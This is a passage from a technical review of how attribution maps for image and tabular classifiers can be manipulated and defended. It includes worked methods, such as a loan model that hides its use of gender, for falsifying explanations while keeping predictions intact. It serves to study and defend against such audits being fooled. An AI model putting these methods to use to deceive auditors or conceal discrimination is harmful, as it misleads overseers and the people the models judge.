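Average accuracy can also hide a loss in the classes that the manipulator cares about. Heo and colleagues checked this for the class swap and concluded that the losses were spread over all 1,000 classes. Their figures mostly support this, but in VGG19 with LRP, where the swap worked best, accuracy on firetrucks fell from 94% to 78%. That was the largest change in the comparison, though it amounts to eight photographs, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. In the other manipulated networks, accuracy on the two swapped classes moved by up to eight points in either direction.

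The new maps are false only if the network did not start to rely on the edges of images. A perturbation test on one of the DenseNet121 networks suggested that it had not, since the manipulated network still depended on the regions that the original map had highlighted.

### Do maps from other methods change as well?

An auditor could use a different explanation method from the one the manipulator trained against. Heo and colleagues tested this by training against one method and computing maps with another. In ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the passive penalties on LRP also falsified 36% to 67% of the Grad-CAM maps. Penalties on Grad-CAM falsified at most 22% of the LRP maps, and usually fewer than 6%.

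Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to the fact that all these methods use gradients in some form, but they don't explain the asymmetry. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM reduces all the gradients of a feature map to one average. Training may be able to change a few averages while leaving most of the LRP map as it was, whereas a change large enough to alter LRP is likely to change the averages too. This explanation fits VGG19 less well, since passive penalties on Grad-CAM transferred to LRP there about as well as the other way round, or better.

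Training a network to falsify one attribution method's maps can also falsify another's. When Heo and colleagues trained ResNet50 to swap the LRP maps of elephants and firetrucks, the Grad-CAM maps met the threshold for a successful swap more than twice as often as the LRP maps did (90.5% against 34.0% for elephants).

A manipulator can also target several attribution methods at once. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, trained networks whose maps show the number 42. They replaced the classification loss with a term that keeps the outputs close to those of the original network, and added a second term that pulls the map toward the picture of the 42. A single manipulated network showed the 42 under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the manipulated maps scored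 about 0.8 against the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The images came from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), so the change in accuracy may not stay this small in networks as large as those of Heo and colleagues.

### Noise on the weights, adversarial training and SmoothGrad

If an attacker alters an image slightly to cause a misclassification, adding a little random noise to the image can reveal the attack, because the mistake often disappears. Heo and colleagues tested whether adding noise to a network's weights would similarly reveal that the network had been manipulated. They added increasing amounts of noise to the original ResNet50 and to the version whose LRP maps showed the frame. The accuracy of the two networks fell almost in parallel, so the noise did not expose the manipulation. The success rate also changed little,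 which means the noise did not undo the manipulation either.

NeurIPS reviewers asked whether further training on the ordinary classification loss would bring the original maps back. Heo and colleagues report no experiment on this. The question matters because many people who download a network fine-tune it before they use it.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail, did not prevent the manipulation either. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 this way, then added the location penalty on Grad-CAM while continuing the adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary and altered images stayed about the same, but the heatmaps moved to the frame. They showed accuracy curves and some example heatmaps for this one network, but gave no success rate. More recently, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reported that adversarial training usually makes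 gradient maps sparser and steadier when the input changes, but can make them less steady under changes that preserve the prediction. Smoothing the feature maps during training reduced that problem.

SmoothGrad maps were harder to falsify. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 with a penalty on gradient maps to shift the highlighted regions toward the image frame, the network lost around 10 points of Top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false. An auditor who also had the original network would notice a loss that large, and it makes the network less useful even when the original isn't available.

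The reason lies in the averaging over noisy copies of the input. Let $g(x)$ be the change that the manipulation makes to the logit. Then the change in SmoothGrad, in the limit of many copies, is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial g(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\, g(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise $\varepsilon$. If $g$ stays between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ on all the copies, the right-hand side cannot exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\delta/\sigma$, or about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$. The same limit holds for the length of the whole gradient and not just for one pixel. For the sawtooth of Viering and colleagues, whose slope was 100, $\delta$ is 0.01, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the change in SmoothGrad is at most 0.08. To falsify SmoothGrad by much, the manipulator therefore has to change the logit itself by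 a noticeable amount.

However, the manipulator needs to preserve the logit only on real images, not on noisy copies. If the network can change its scores on the noisy copies without changing them on the photographs, the limit gives no protection. This was apparently difficult in VGG19, but it is not always difficult. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, manipulated a text classifier so that SmoothGrad ranked an irrelevant first word highest in 98.3% of cases, whereas integrated gradients did so in only 2.8%. The experiment of Heo and colleagues also seems to have penalized the plain gradient rather than SmoothGrad, so a network trained directly against SmoothGrad might lose less accuracy.

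Heo and colleagues expected methods that combine gradients from many points to be generally harder to fool. Integrated gradients, one such method, mostly withstood the manipulation of text models but not the manipulation by Anders and colleagues. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. The division depends on the gradients along a path from, say, a black image to the photograph, and almost none of the points on that path are real images.

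### Hiding reliance on a sensitive feature

The heatmap experiments show that training can move a map, but the motivating worry was about networks that judge people. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, studied this on four data sets: Adult income, German credit records, a bank's marketing data, and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants. They trained ordinary networks with up to nine hidden layers and then continued for 100 steps with the objective

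$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \alpha = 3,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of the sensitive feature $j$, such as gender, for person $i$. The penalty is on the slope of the loss, whereas Heo and colleagues had worked with the logit of one class. Dimanov and colleagues expected this to generalize better across explanation methods, because the loss contains information about the other classes too.

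The six methods tested were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LIME and an approximation of SHAP. For the Adult data, the table gives the average number of people in the training set for whom each method ranked gender among the five most important features.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
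| Integrated gradients | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |

After the manipulation, gender usually ranked as the least important feature. The effect carried over to people outside the training data.

This training changed the networks more than Dimanov and colleagues' phrase "little change in accuracy" suggests. Across ten combinations of data set and feature, test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points, and between 7% and 19% of the predictions changed. For race in the Adult data, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, but 10.4% of people got a different prediction. Since there are only two possible predictions, these figures imply that about 6.6% of people went from a correct to an incorrect prediction and about 3.8% went the other way. Because such changes partly cancel out, accuracy alone can make two networks look more alike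 than they are.

It is easy to see how a network can use a feature without any slope in it. Suppose the income model is

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2\,s(x_2) + 1, \qquad s(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3 .$$

The function $s$ is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so every applicant gets the same score as before. Its slope, $6t(1-t)$, is zero at both points, so the gradient for race and gradient times input are zero for every applicant, even though belonging to the group still lowers the score by two points. The whole drop happens at race values between 0 and 1, which no applicant has.

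This trick alone would not work on integrated gradients, however. From a baseline of zeros, they add up the slopes between 0 and 1 and return the correct $-2$. LIME should also detect the feature's effect, because it queries the model with the feature switched off. All six methods gave the feature less importance, which suggests that something else happened too. The networks may have come to depend less on the gender column and more on columns that reveal gender, such as relationship status, which can be "husband" or "wife" in the Adult data. Dimanov and colleagues raise this possibility.

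They argue that the networks still used the sensitive feature. The manipulated networks were more accurate than networks trained with that feature held constant, and plots of the average prediction against the feature showed that it could still make a considerable difference. But six standard measures of fairness did not change in a consistent direction. Some manipulated networks treated the groups less equally than the originals did, and others treated them more equally. The experiment doesn't show how much of each drop in attribution was concealment and how much was a real change in the network, so it is weaker evidence of deception than the table suggests.

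Dimanov and colleagues also show that a model can be grossly unfair with respect to a feature whose attribution is correctly zero. In their example, a model decides on five people using a single feature, which is not age. Of the four mature people, the two who deserve a good outcome get it and the two who don't are refused. The only young person deserves it but is also refused. Any faithful method would give age an attribution of zero, and an auditor who took this as proof of fairness would be wrong even though nobody had manipulated anything.

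### Explaining the difference between logits

Piland and colleagues (2025, 2026) tried to refine the manipulation of Heo and colleagues and to find a remedy for it. They also trained networks to produce maps that highlight the border, but tried to make these maps less conspicuous. A heatmap's entropy measures how widely it spreads. Their border map marks 28 of the 49 positions in a 7 × 7 grid, which gives an entropy of $\ln 28 \approx 3.33$, close to the published average of 3.35 for some networks that had learned from human annotations where to look.

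They first used it on photographs of eyes. The network had to tell real irises from six other categories, including printouts, textured contact lenses and the eyes of dead people. Five networks trained toward the border map averaged a score of 0.977 on the test images, and five trained toward maps drawn with human help averaged 0.972. Training toward the false map did not lower the score, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps showed the border as intended.

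Their remedy, DiffGradCAM, changes what Grad-CAM explains. In place of the logit $z_c$ it uses

$$\Delta_c = z_c - \beta(z_j : j \neq c),$$

where $\beta$ summarizes the logits of all the other classes. Piland and colleagues tried the mean, the maximum, and a smooth version of the maximum, $\log\big(\tfrac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}\big)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With the smooth version, $\Delta_c$ is exactly the log-odds of class $c$, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, plus a constant. With any of the three, a term common to all the logits cancels.

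In ordinary networks, the version that subtracts the mean gave almost the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM. This is expected, because raising all the logits by the same amount does not change the classification loss. The changes that the loss makes to the last layer's weights in each training step therefore sum to zero over the classes. The usual weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, then removes any part that the classes' weights shared at the start, so subtracting the mean takes away almost nothing. A penalty on a Grad-CAM map is different because it depends on a single logit. Training can lower the penalty by building up a shared part, without reducing accuracy, and some of the manipulation by Heo and colleagues may well have worked this way.

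Piland and colleagues tested the remedy by training four ImageNet networks toward the border map for one pass through the data. They measured the mean squared difference between the maps before and after this training on 5,000 images, with all maps scaled to the range 0 to 1. A lower number means the manipulation changed the map less.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
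|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, smooth maximum | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

With the mean, the difference helped a great deal in three networks and not at all in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most recent of the four designs. Cancelling the common part can't be the whole explanation, because the two versions with a maximum cancel it just as exactly and did no better than Grad-CAM in DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM++, which weights positions unequally when it combines the gradients, explains a single logit and cancels nothing, yet it was about as stable as DiffGradCAM with the mean in the first three networks. Piland and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracy for the manipulated networks, so we can't tell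 from this experiment whether the networks kept their accuracy.

For the networks built by hand, algebra is enough to show, without an experiment, that a logit difference removes whatever the manipulator added equally to all the logits but does not generally remove anything else.

| Construction | Where the change enters | Does a logit difference remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corner activations, Lerma and Lucas | the same term in every logit | yes |
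| Input-dependent map and sticker, Viering and colleagues | the same sawtooth in every logit | yes |
| Constant map and smiley, Viering and colleagues | the first fully connected layer | not in general |
| Shifted inputs, Kindermans and colleagues | the data and the first layer's bias | no |
| Fast ripple, Srinivas and Fleuret | the loss | no |
| Loan model, Anders and colleagues | the log-odds | no |

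Taking the difference between the logits also reveals the effect of race, which the developer hid by adding $2x_2$ to both logits of the income model. The difference is $(3x_1 + 1) - 2x_2$, the original score.

For the constant map and the smiley, explaining the difference between two logits changes the heatmap but does not restore the original one. Suppose a simplified network has two units after the added feature map, each connected to it with a weight of 100. The cat logit is twice the first unit, and the dog logit equals the second. A small rise at one position of the added map would raise the cat logit at a rate of 200 and the dog logit at a rate of 100. The cat logit minus the dog logit has a slope of 100, so the added map still dominates the heatmap for "cat". For "dog", the subtraction is reversed and the slope is $-100$, so Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves the heatmap blank.

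Taking the difference between two logits doesn't help with the loan model of Anders and colleagues either, because the model is a logistic regression and its single output, the log-odds of approval, is already that difference. The score is $0.9$ times gender plus $0.1$ times income. The bank adds a third input, the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and then adds $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$ to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, but it changes the gradient from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, which makes gender look negligible.

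Piland and colleagues did not train a network against DiffGradCAM itself, so their results describe a manipulator who doesn't know which method the auditor will use. Dimanov and colleagues come close to the missing experiment. With two classes, the loss of a prediction is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta_c})$, a function of the logit difference and nothing else, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = -(1 - p_c)\,\frac{\partial \Delta_c}{\partial x_j}.$$

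Penalizing the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the gender column moved gender from among the most important features to the bottom of the ranking.

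## Why do correct predictions leave the explanation open?

The networks that Heo and colleagues and Dimanov and colleagues manipulated kept most of their accuracy while their maps changed completely. Anders and colleagues explain why maps can change so much while predictions barely do. For example, in MNIST's images of handwritten digits, the top left pixel is black, with the value 0. A unit in the first layer multiplies this pixel by a weight, and 0 times any weight is 0, so a developer can set the weight to 1,000 without changing any predictions. But the gradient for that pixel depends on the weight, so the heatmap can highlight a corner where no digit has any ink.

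Most pixels vary, but they vary together. If two neighbouring pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value in every image, a developer could add $1000\,(x_1 - x_2)$ to the score. The predictions would stay the same, but the two pixels would get enormous gradients of opposite sign. Real images contain many such regularities, though most are less exact. An image with $D$ pixel values is a point in $D$-dimensional space, but the data manifold has far fewer dimensions, $d$. At any image, a few directions of change lead to other realistic images, for instance with a thicker stroke or a slight tilt. These directions make up the tangent space at that image. Directions at right angles to it produce changes such as speckled noise, which the data never contain.

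We can therefore use training and test images to measure how the score changes along the manifold, but not at right angles to it. Two networks can give the same score to every realistic image and still have completely different slopes in the other $D - d$ directions, which make up most of the gradient.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that ordinary training really does leave these slopes alone in a simple case. Their network has two layers, of which only the first learns, and the data lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a unit's weights by some combination of the training inputs, so the weights move only within the subspace. The part of the weights at right angles to it keeps its random starting values, however long training lasts. If $k$ of the $m$ units are active at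 an input, then with high probability the part of the gradient that points away from the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(D-d)}{2\,m\,D}} .$$

Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make this leftover part smaller. Developers can use these methods to reduce it, but a dishonest developer can instead replace it with a picture.

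### The theorem and its proof

Let $f$ be the score that a network computes, $S$ the data manifold, and $t(x)$ any map that a manipulator would like to see for the input $x$. Anders and colleagues scale the gradient and the target so that all their entries lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. They then prove that another classifier $\tilde f$ exists with

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde f(x)}{\partial x_i} - t_i(x)\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S .$$

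By this theorem, the two classifiers give the same output for every possible data point, so they have the same training, validation and test error. But the gradient map of the second is within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the chosen target, so the maps can be falsified without any loss of accuracy.

For the proof, one picks coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_D$ around a data point in such a way that the data lie exactly where $u_{d+1}, \dots, u_D$ are all zero. On a flat sheet of paper in a room, $u_1$ and $u_2$ would be positions on the sheet and $u_3$ the height above it. The new classifier is

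$$\tilde f(u) = f(u_1, \dots, u_d, 0, \dots, 0) + \sum_{j=d+1}^{D} t_j(u_1, \dots, u_d)\; u_j .$$

On the data, every $u_j$ in the sum is zero, so the added terms vanish and the output does not change. But the slope in direction $j$ is $t_j$, the value the manipulator chose.

This works near one data point, but a curved manifold needs many such patches. Anders and colleagues blend them with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. Blending preserves the slopes on the data even though the weights change from place to place. All patches have the same value there, so the changes in the weights multiply a common number. These changes cancel because the weights always add up to 1.

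The error is zero in the $D - d$ free directions. In each of the other $d$ directions, the old slope and the target both lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so they differ by at most 1. The squared errors therefore add up to at most $d$, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound.

### A loan model that hides its use of gender

The loan model from the previous section is a case in which one can write down the manipulated classifier by hand. Its inputs are gender (1 for men, −1 for women), income, which runs from 0 to 1, and the redundant tax column, so the data obey

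$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0 ,$$

which is the equation of a plane in the three-dimensional space of inputs. The vector $(0, 0.4, -1)$ stands at right angles to this plane, and the bank's trick consists of adding 1,000 times that vector to the weights.

Take a woman with an income of 0.5, who has paid 0.2 in taxes. Her score in the original model is $-0.9 + 0.05 = -0.85$, a probability of 30%. In the new model it is $-0.9 + 200.05 - 200 = -0.85$ again. A man with the same income gets 0.95 in both models, or 72%. Discrimination is as severe as before, but the explanation has changed:

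| Attribution for the woman | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient, manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Gradient times input, original model | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, manipulated model | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 |

Software usually scales a map before drawing it. If it scales the three gradients so that their sizes add up to 1, gender's share falls from 90% to 0.06%, and a bar chart makes the model appear to use only money. SmoothGrad would give the same false numbers, because the gradient of this score is the same everywhere and averaging doesn't change it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, which equal gradient times input in a linear model, would also give them.

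The attribution for gender is still 0.9, and the bank cannot change it by this method. Two applicants who differ only in gender both satisfy the tax equation, so the data determine the model's slope for gender. The bank can only make the other attributions so much larger that gender's looks small beside them. The theorem does not help the bank either, since with $d = 2$ and $D = 3$ it allows a mean squared error of two thirds.

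Anders and colleagues generated the data behind these figures themselves, because the licences of the two credit data sets on which they first tried the method did not allow them to publish the results. The trick also depends on applicants paying exactly 40% tax. If an applicant with an income of 0.25 had paid 39%, the added term would be $1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, which is more than the difference of 1.8 between men and women. A real bank would need a smaller multiplier. With 10 instead of 1,000, the same applicant's score moves by only 0.025, and gender still drops to 6% of the total.

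### Networks that show the number 42

For curved data and deep networks nobody can write down $\tilde f$, so Anders and colleagues looked for it by training. They started from a finished network $f$ and continued with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n \lVert f(x_n) - \tilde f(x_n)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_n \lVert h_{\tilde f}(x_n) - t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_{\tilde f}$ is the attribution map of the new network, $t$ is a picture of the number 42, and $\gamma = 4$ sets the weight of the second term. They used a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and small networks of four layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST. The similarity to the target of about 0.8 also held for test images that the network had not seen in training.

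Their figure of 0.2 percent for the change in accuracy is fair for the two simpler data sets but too low for CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Trained against the gradient | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Trained against gradient times input | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| Trained against integrated gradients | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
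| Trained against LRP | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, or 39 to 94 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. An auditor would still find this hard to notice, but the exact agreement in the theorem does not hold here.

### How far do the premises hold?

The argument depends on real data having a small intrinsic dimension $d$. Researchers usually estimate $d$ from samples by counting the neighbours within some radius of a data point. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by about $2^d$. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours were counted. The method gave about ten when the researchers tested it on images from a generator with ten free inputs.

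Others think these numbers are too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) applied the same estimator to two sets of artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions and got between 34 and 40. The paper's own method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Close to the manifold, the model's corrections point straight back to it, so the number of directions in which they never point is an estimate of the manifold's dimension. This method gave 98 and 100 on the two artificial sets. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), the estimates from eight methods range from 8 to 85 for the digit 1 alone.

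The fifth column of the table gives the square root of $d/D$, the typical error per pixel that the theorem allows. The last column covers a manipulator who, like the bank, makes the free slopes so large that the fixed ones have little effect. If the target has no special relation to the data, the cosine of the angle between map and target (1 is a perfect match) then approaches $\sqrt{1 - d/D}$.

| Data | $D$ | Estimate of $d$ | $d/D$ | Typical error | Best match |
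|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Pope and colleagues | 784 | 13 | 1.7% | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| MNIST (digit 9), Stanczuk and colleagues | 784 | 152 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues | 3,072 | 26 | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet, Pope and colleagues | 150,528 | 43 | 0.03% | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

With the highest estimate, the theorem guarantees almost nothing for MNIST, because it allows an error of 0.44 when the entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and a blank map would do about as well. Even so, a manipulator who exaggerates can still come close to the target. For large photographs, the argument would fail only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

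The scaling to $\pm\tfrac12$ requires the network's slopes to have some maximum $C$, as they do in any ReLU network. In the original units, the bound on the gradient becomes $4C^2 d/D$, so one very steep spot weakens it everywhere. Suppose most slopes of an ImageNet network are around 0.01 but the steepest is 1. The bound then allows a typical error of 0.03 per pixel, three times the size of most slopes. The manipulator can compensate by choosing a stronger target, because scaling all of a heatmap's values together doesn't change how it looks.

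The proof's error figure may not apply to a heatmap, because the proof measures errors in coordinates aligned with the manifold, while a heatmap is made of pixels. Suppose a data set's images have 1,000 pixels and differ only in overall brightness, so $d = 1$, and the network ignores brightness. Brightening an image raises all its pixels equally, so the gradient's 1,000 slopes, one per pixel, must sum to zero. If the target is 0.5 at every pixel, the closest possible gradient is zero everywhere, and its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with the proof's 0.001.

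The error that the manipulator cannot remove is in fact

$$\frac{1}{D}\,\big\lVert P\,(\nabla f - t)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the tangent space, that is, keeps only the part that runs along the data. For targets that have nothing to do with the data this is $d/D$ or less on average, which is why a 42 on a picture of a frog is no problem. But "any target" is too strong. The manipulator has the least freedom over changes that occur in real data, such as a change of gender in the loan model.

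The theorem concerns smooth functions in general, so it does not guarantee that a network of a given size can represent $\tilde f$ or that training will find it. The evidence for both comes from the experiments, which used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Heo and colleagues worked with full-sized networks, and their attempt to swap the elephant and firetruck maps failed in DenseNet121. Their maps came from inner layers of the network, where this theorem about inputs does not apply directly, but the failure suggests that training may not find a false map even if one exists.

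Anders and colleagues prove the theorem for the gradient, gradient times input and one form of LRP. For gradient times input, the proof also requires that no relevant input coordinate is zero, because the map is always zero where the input is zero. On raw MNIST digits, for example, the map could never show a 42 on the black background. Anders and colleagues therefore shift the data so that none of these coordinates is zero. The experiment of Kindermans and colleagues with shifted inputs showed that such a shift is harmless for the network, but it changes the map. The form of LRP in the proof is the same as gradient times input in ReLU networks, provided the denominators include the bias terms. The LRP maps in the experiments follow other rules, so the evidence that they can be manipulated comes only from the experiments.

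The theorem controls gradients only at the data points, not along the path from the baseline, so the proof does not cover integrated gradients. But correct predictions leave the network unconstrained along most of that path. Completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, is a weak constraint if the baseline is a black image whose score nobody checks.

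### Keeping only the part that runs along the data

If the false part of a map lies at right angles to the data, one can remove it. Anders and colleagues propose to replace the explanation $h(x)$ by its projection

$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x) .$$

Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the manifold also have the same slopes along it, so $P\nabla \tilde f = P\nabla f$. The original network and every manipulated copy get the same projected map.

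In the loan example the tangent space consists of the gender direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and the direction in which income rises and taxes rise with it, $(0, 1, 0.4)$. For the original weights, the income direction gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, and for the manipulated ones $400.1 \times 1 - 1000 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ as well. Dividing by the squared length $1 + 0.4^2 = 1.16$ and multiplying by the direction again gives

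$$\hat h = (0.9,\ 0.086,\ 0.034)$$

for both models, and gender is back on top.

Taxes get a small attribution here even for the original model, which does not use them. The projection makes this unavoidable because income and taxes always vary together in these data. The same would happen if a postcode column always had the same value as the race column. A model that subtracts two points for race and a model that subtracts two points for the postcode would both get $(-1, -1)$. An auditor could see that the model disadvantages the group but not which column is responsible.

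### Estimating the projection

In practice, one has to estimate $P$. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface through an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. They chose 30 dimensions because that was enough to reconstruct the images well. This number lies between the estimates of 13 by Pope and colleagues and 152 by Stanczuk and colleagues. If the higher estimate is right, the projection used by Anders and colleagues discards a good deal of genuine explanation.

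CIFAR-10 has too few images to estimate tangent directions from nearest neighbours, because the nearest neighbour of a frog photograph is not a slightly different photograph of the same frog. Anders and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses images to a short code and rebuilds them with a decoder. Small changes to the code produce small, realistic changes to the image, so the decoder's matrix of derivatives contains the tangent directions. A singular value decomposition picks out the most important ones. The computation took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors. Anders and colleagues called the same task for ImageNet "expensive and challenging".

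The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, and the 42 no longer appeared. The projected maps were also less noisy than ordinary gradients. On FashionMNIST they did well in a perturbation test. In this test, software filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings to keep the images closer to real ones.

Anders and colleagues then trained networks to show the 42 in the projected maps themselves. The results resembled the target much less than in the attack on ordinary maps, even with $\gamma$ raised from 4 to 9 on FashionMNIST. This attack could not work if the projection were perfect and the trained network agreed perfectly with the original on the data, so any success must come from errors in the estimate of $P$ or from small changes in the predictions.

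The theorem assumes that the two networks agree exactly at every point of the manifold, but an auditor can compare them only at a finite number of images, and only up to small differences. A ripple like that of Srinivas and Fleuret can make the score very steep while hardly changing its value. If the ripple runs along the data, the projection keeps it. The networks' resistance in this experiment suggests that training does not easily find such ripples, but somebody might still build one by hand.

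Columns with only a few possible values are a more basic difficulty. Gender in the loan data is either 1 or −1, so the applicants lie on two parallel lines, one for men and one for women, and the only direction along the data is the one in which income and taxes rise. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem by projecting onto the whole plane, which they knew from the tax equation. Nearest neighbours, which they used for MNIST, would not have worked here. A man and a woman are at least 2 apart, while two women are never more than about 1.1 apart, so all the nearest neighbours of a woman are women. The best line through them has no gender component, and the projected explanation would be $(0, 0.086, 0.034)$. The remedy would then hide the discrimination even in the original, unmanipulated model.

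### Does the removed part matter?

Anders and colleagues regard the slopes at right angles to the data as noise that training happened to leave behind. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, go further and propose that an attribution can only be a meaningful explanation if it lies along the data. They measured the fraction of an attribution's length that lies along the data. On a version of MNIST with 10 known dimensions out of 1,024, this fraction was 0.31 for the gradients of an ordinary network and 0.40 for gradient times input, compared with about 0.1 for a random map. Since squared lengths add up, 0.31 means about nine tenths of the gradient's squared length was at right angles to the data.

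They also showed people the two parts of a map and asked which was more structured. In 600 comparisons, people chose the part along the data 580 times and never chose the other part.

However, Bordt and colleagues point out that a random map within the tangent space also looks structured, although it has no connection with the network. Projecting almost any map onto this space makes it look more plausible, so a tidy projected map is no evidence of faithfulness. They conclude that lying in the tangent space is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

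The projection may not always be necessary. An auditor who asks why a network refused a real applicant doesn't need to know how it behaves on impossible ones. But an auditor may also want to know whether the network contains a hidden trigger, like the sticker that Viering and colleagues used. Triggers are designed to be absent from ordinary data, so a steep slope away from the data is a warning sign, and the projection removes it.

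A developer can also train the network so that its map needs little cleaning up. In the experiment of Bordt and colleagues, adversarial training raised the share along the data from 0.31 to 0.68, and it raised this share on every data set where they tried it. They also prove that good test accuracy alone does not ensure this, because a network with no test errors can have gradients along the data for half of the inputs and at right angles to it for the other half. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a general condition: if a network reacts less to changes that lead away from the data than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately along the data. Too much of this robustness also affects accuracy. Such training protects only against accidentally misleading maps, because the developer who would have to apply it is the person the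 auditor suspects.

### Work on larger images since 2020

Later researchers have used image generators to bring the data manifold into attribution methods for larger images, but they mostly keep the full gradient and change the path along which integrated gradients add up the slopes. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), the path follows the curved surface that a generator has learned, which makes the maps harder to falsify by altering the input image. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues work with ImageNet and two smaller sets of photographs of pets and flowers. They encode the baseline and the image with an autoencoder that others have already trained, which avoids most of the computation that Anders and colleagues needed. They then move from one code to the other in steps, first changing the parts of the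 code to which the score is least sensitive. At each step they decode the code into an image and take the gradient there.

Kim and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes an autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly. They acknowledge that real autoencoders don't, but report that these are still useful. They use standard classifiers such as VGG16 and ResNet18 in their comparisons, and aim to produce cleaner maps for ordinary networks.

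Such a path would not protect an auditor against a manipulated network. In the loan model, a path can run from a woman with no income and no taxes to the woman with 0.5 and 0.2, with taxes at 40% of income throughout, so that every point satisfies the tax equation. The method multiplies each slope by the distance its input has moved. For the original model, this gives $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ for income and 0 for taxes. For the manipulated model, it gives $400.1 \times 0.5 = 200.05$ for income and $-1000 \times 0.2 = -200$ for taxes. The totals agree because both models assign the same scores to the two women, but the split between the inputs is as false as before. The manipulated model's slopes still contain the part that points away from the data, which only a projection removes.

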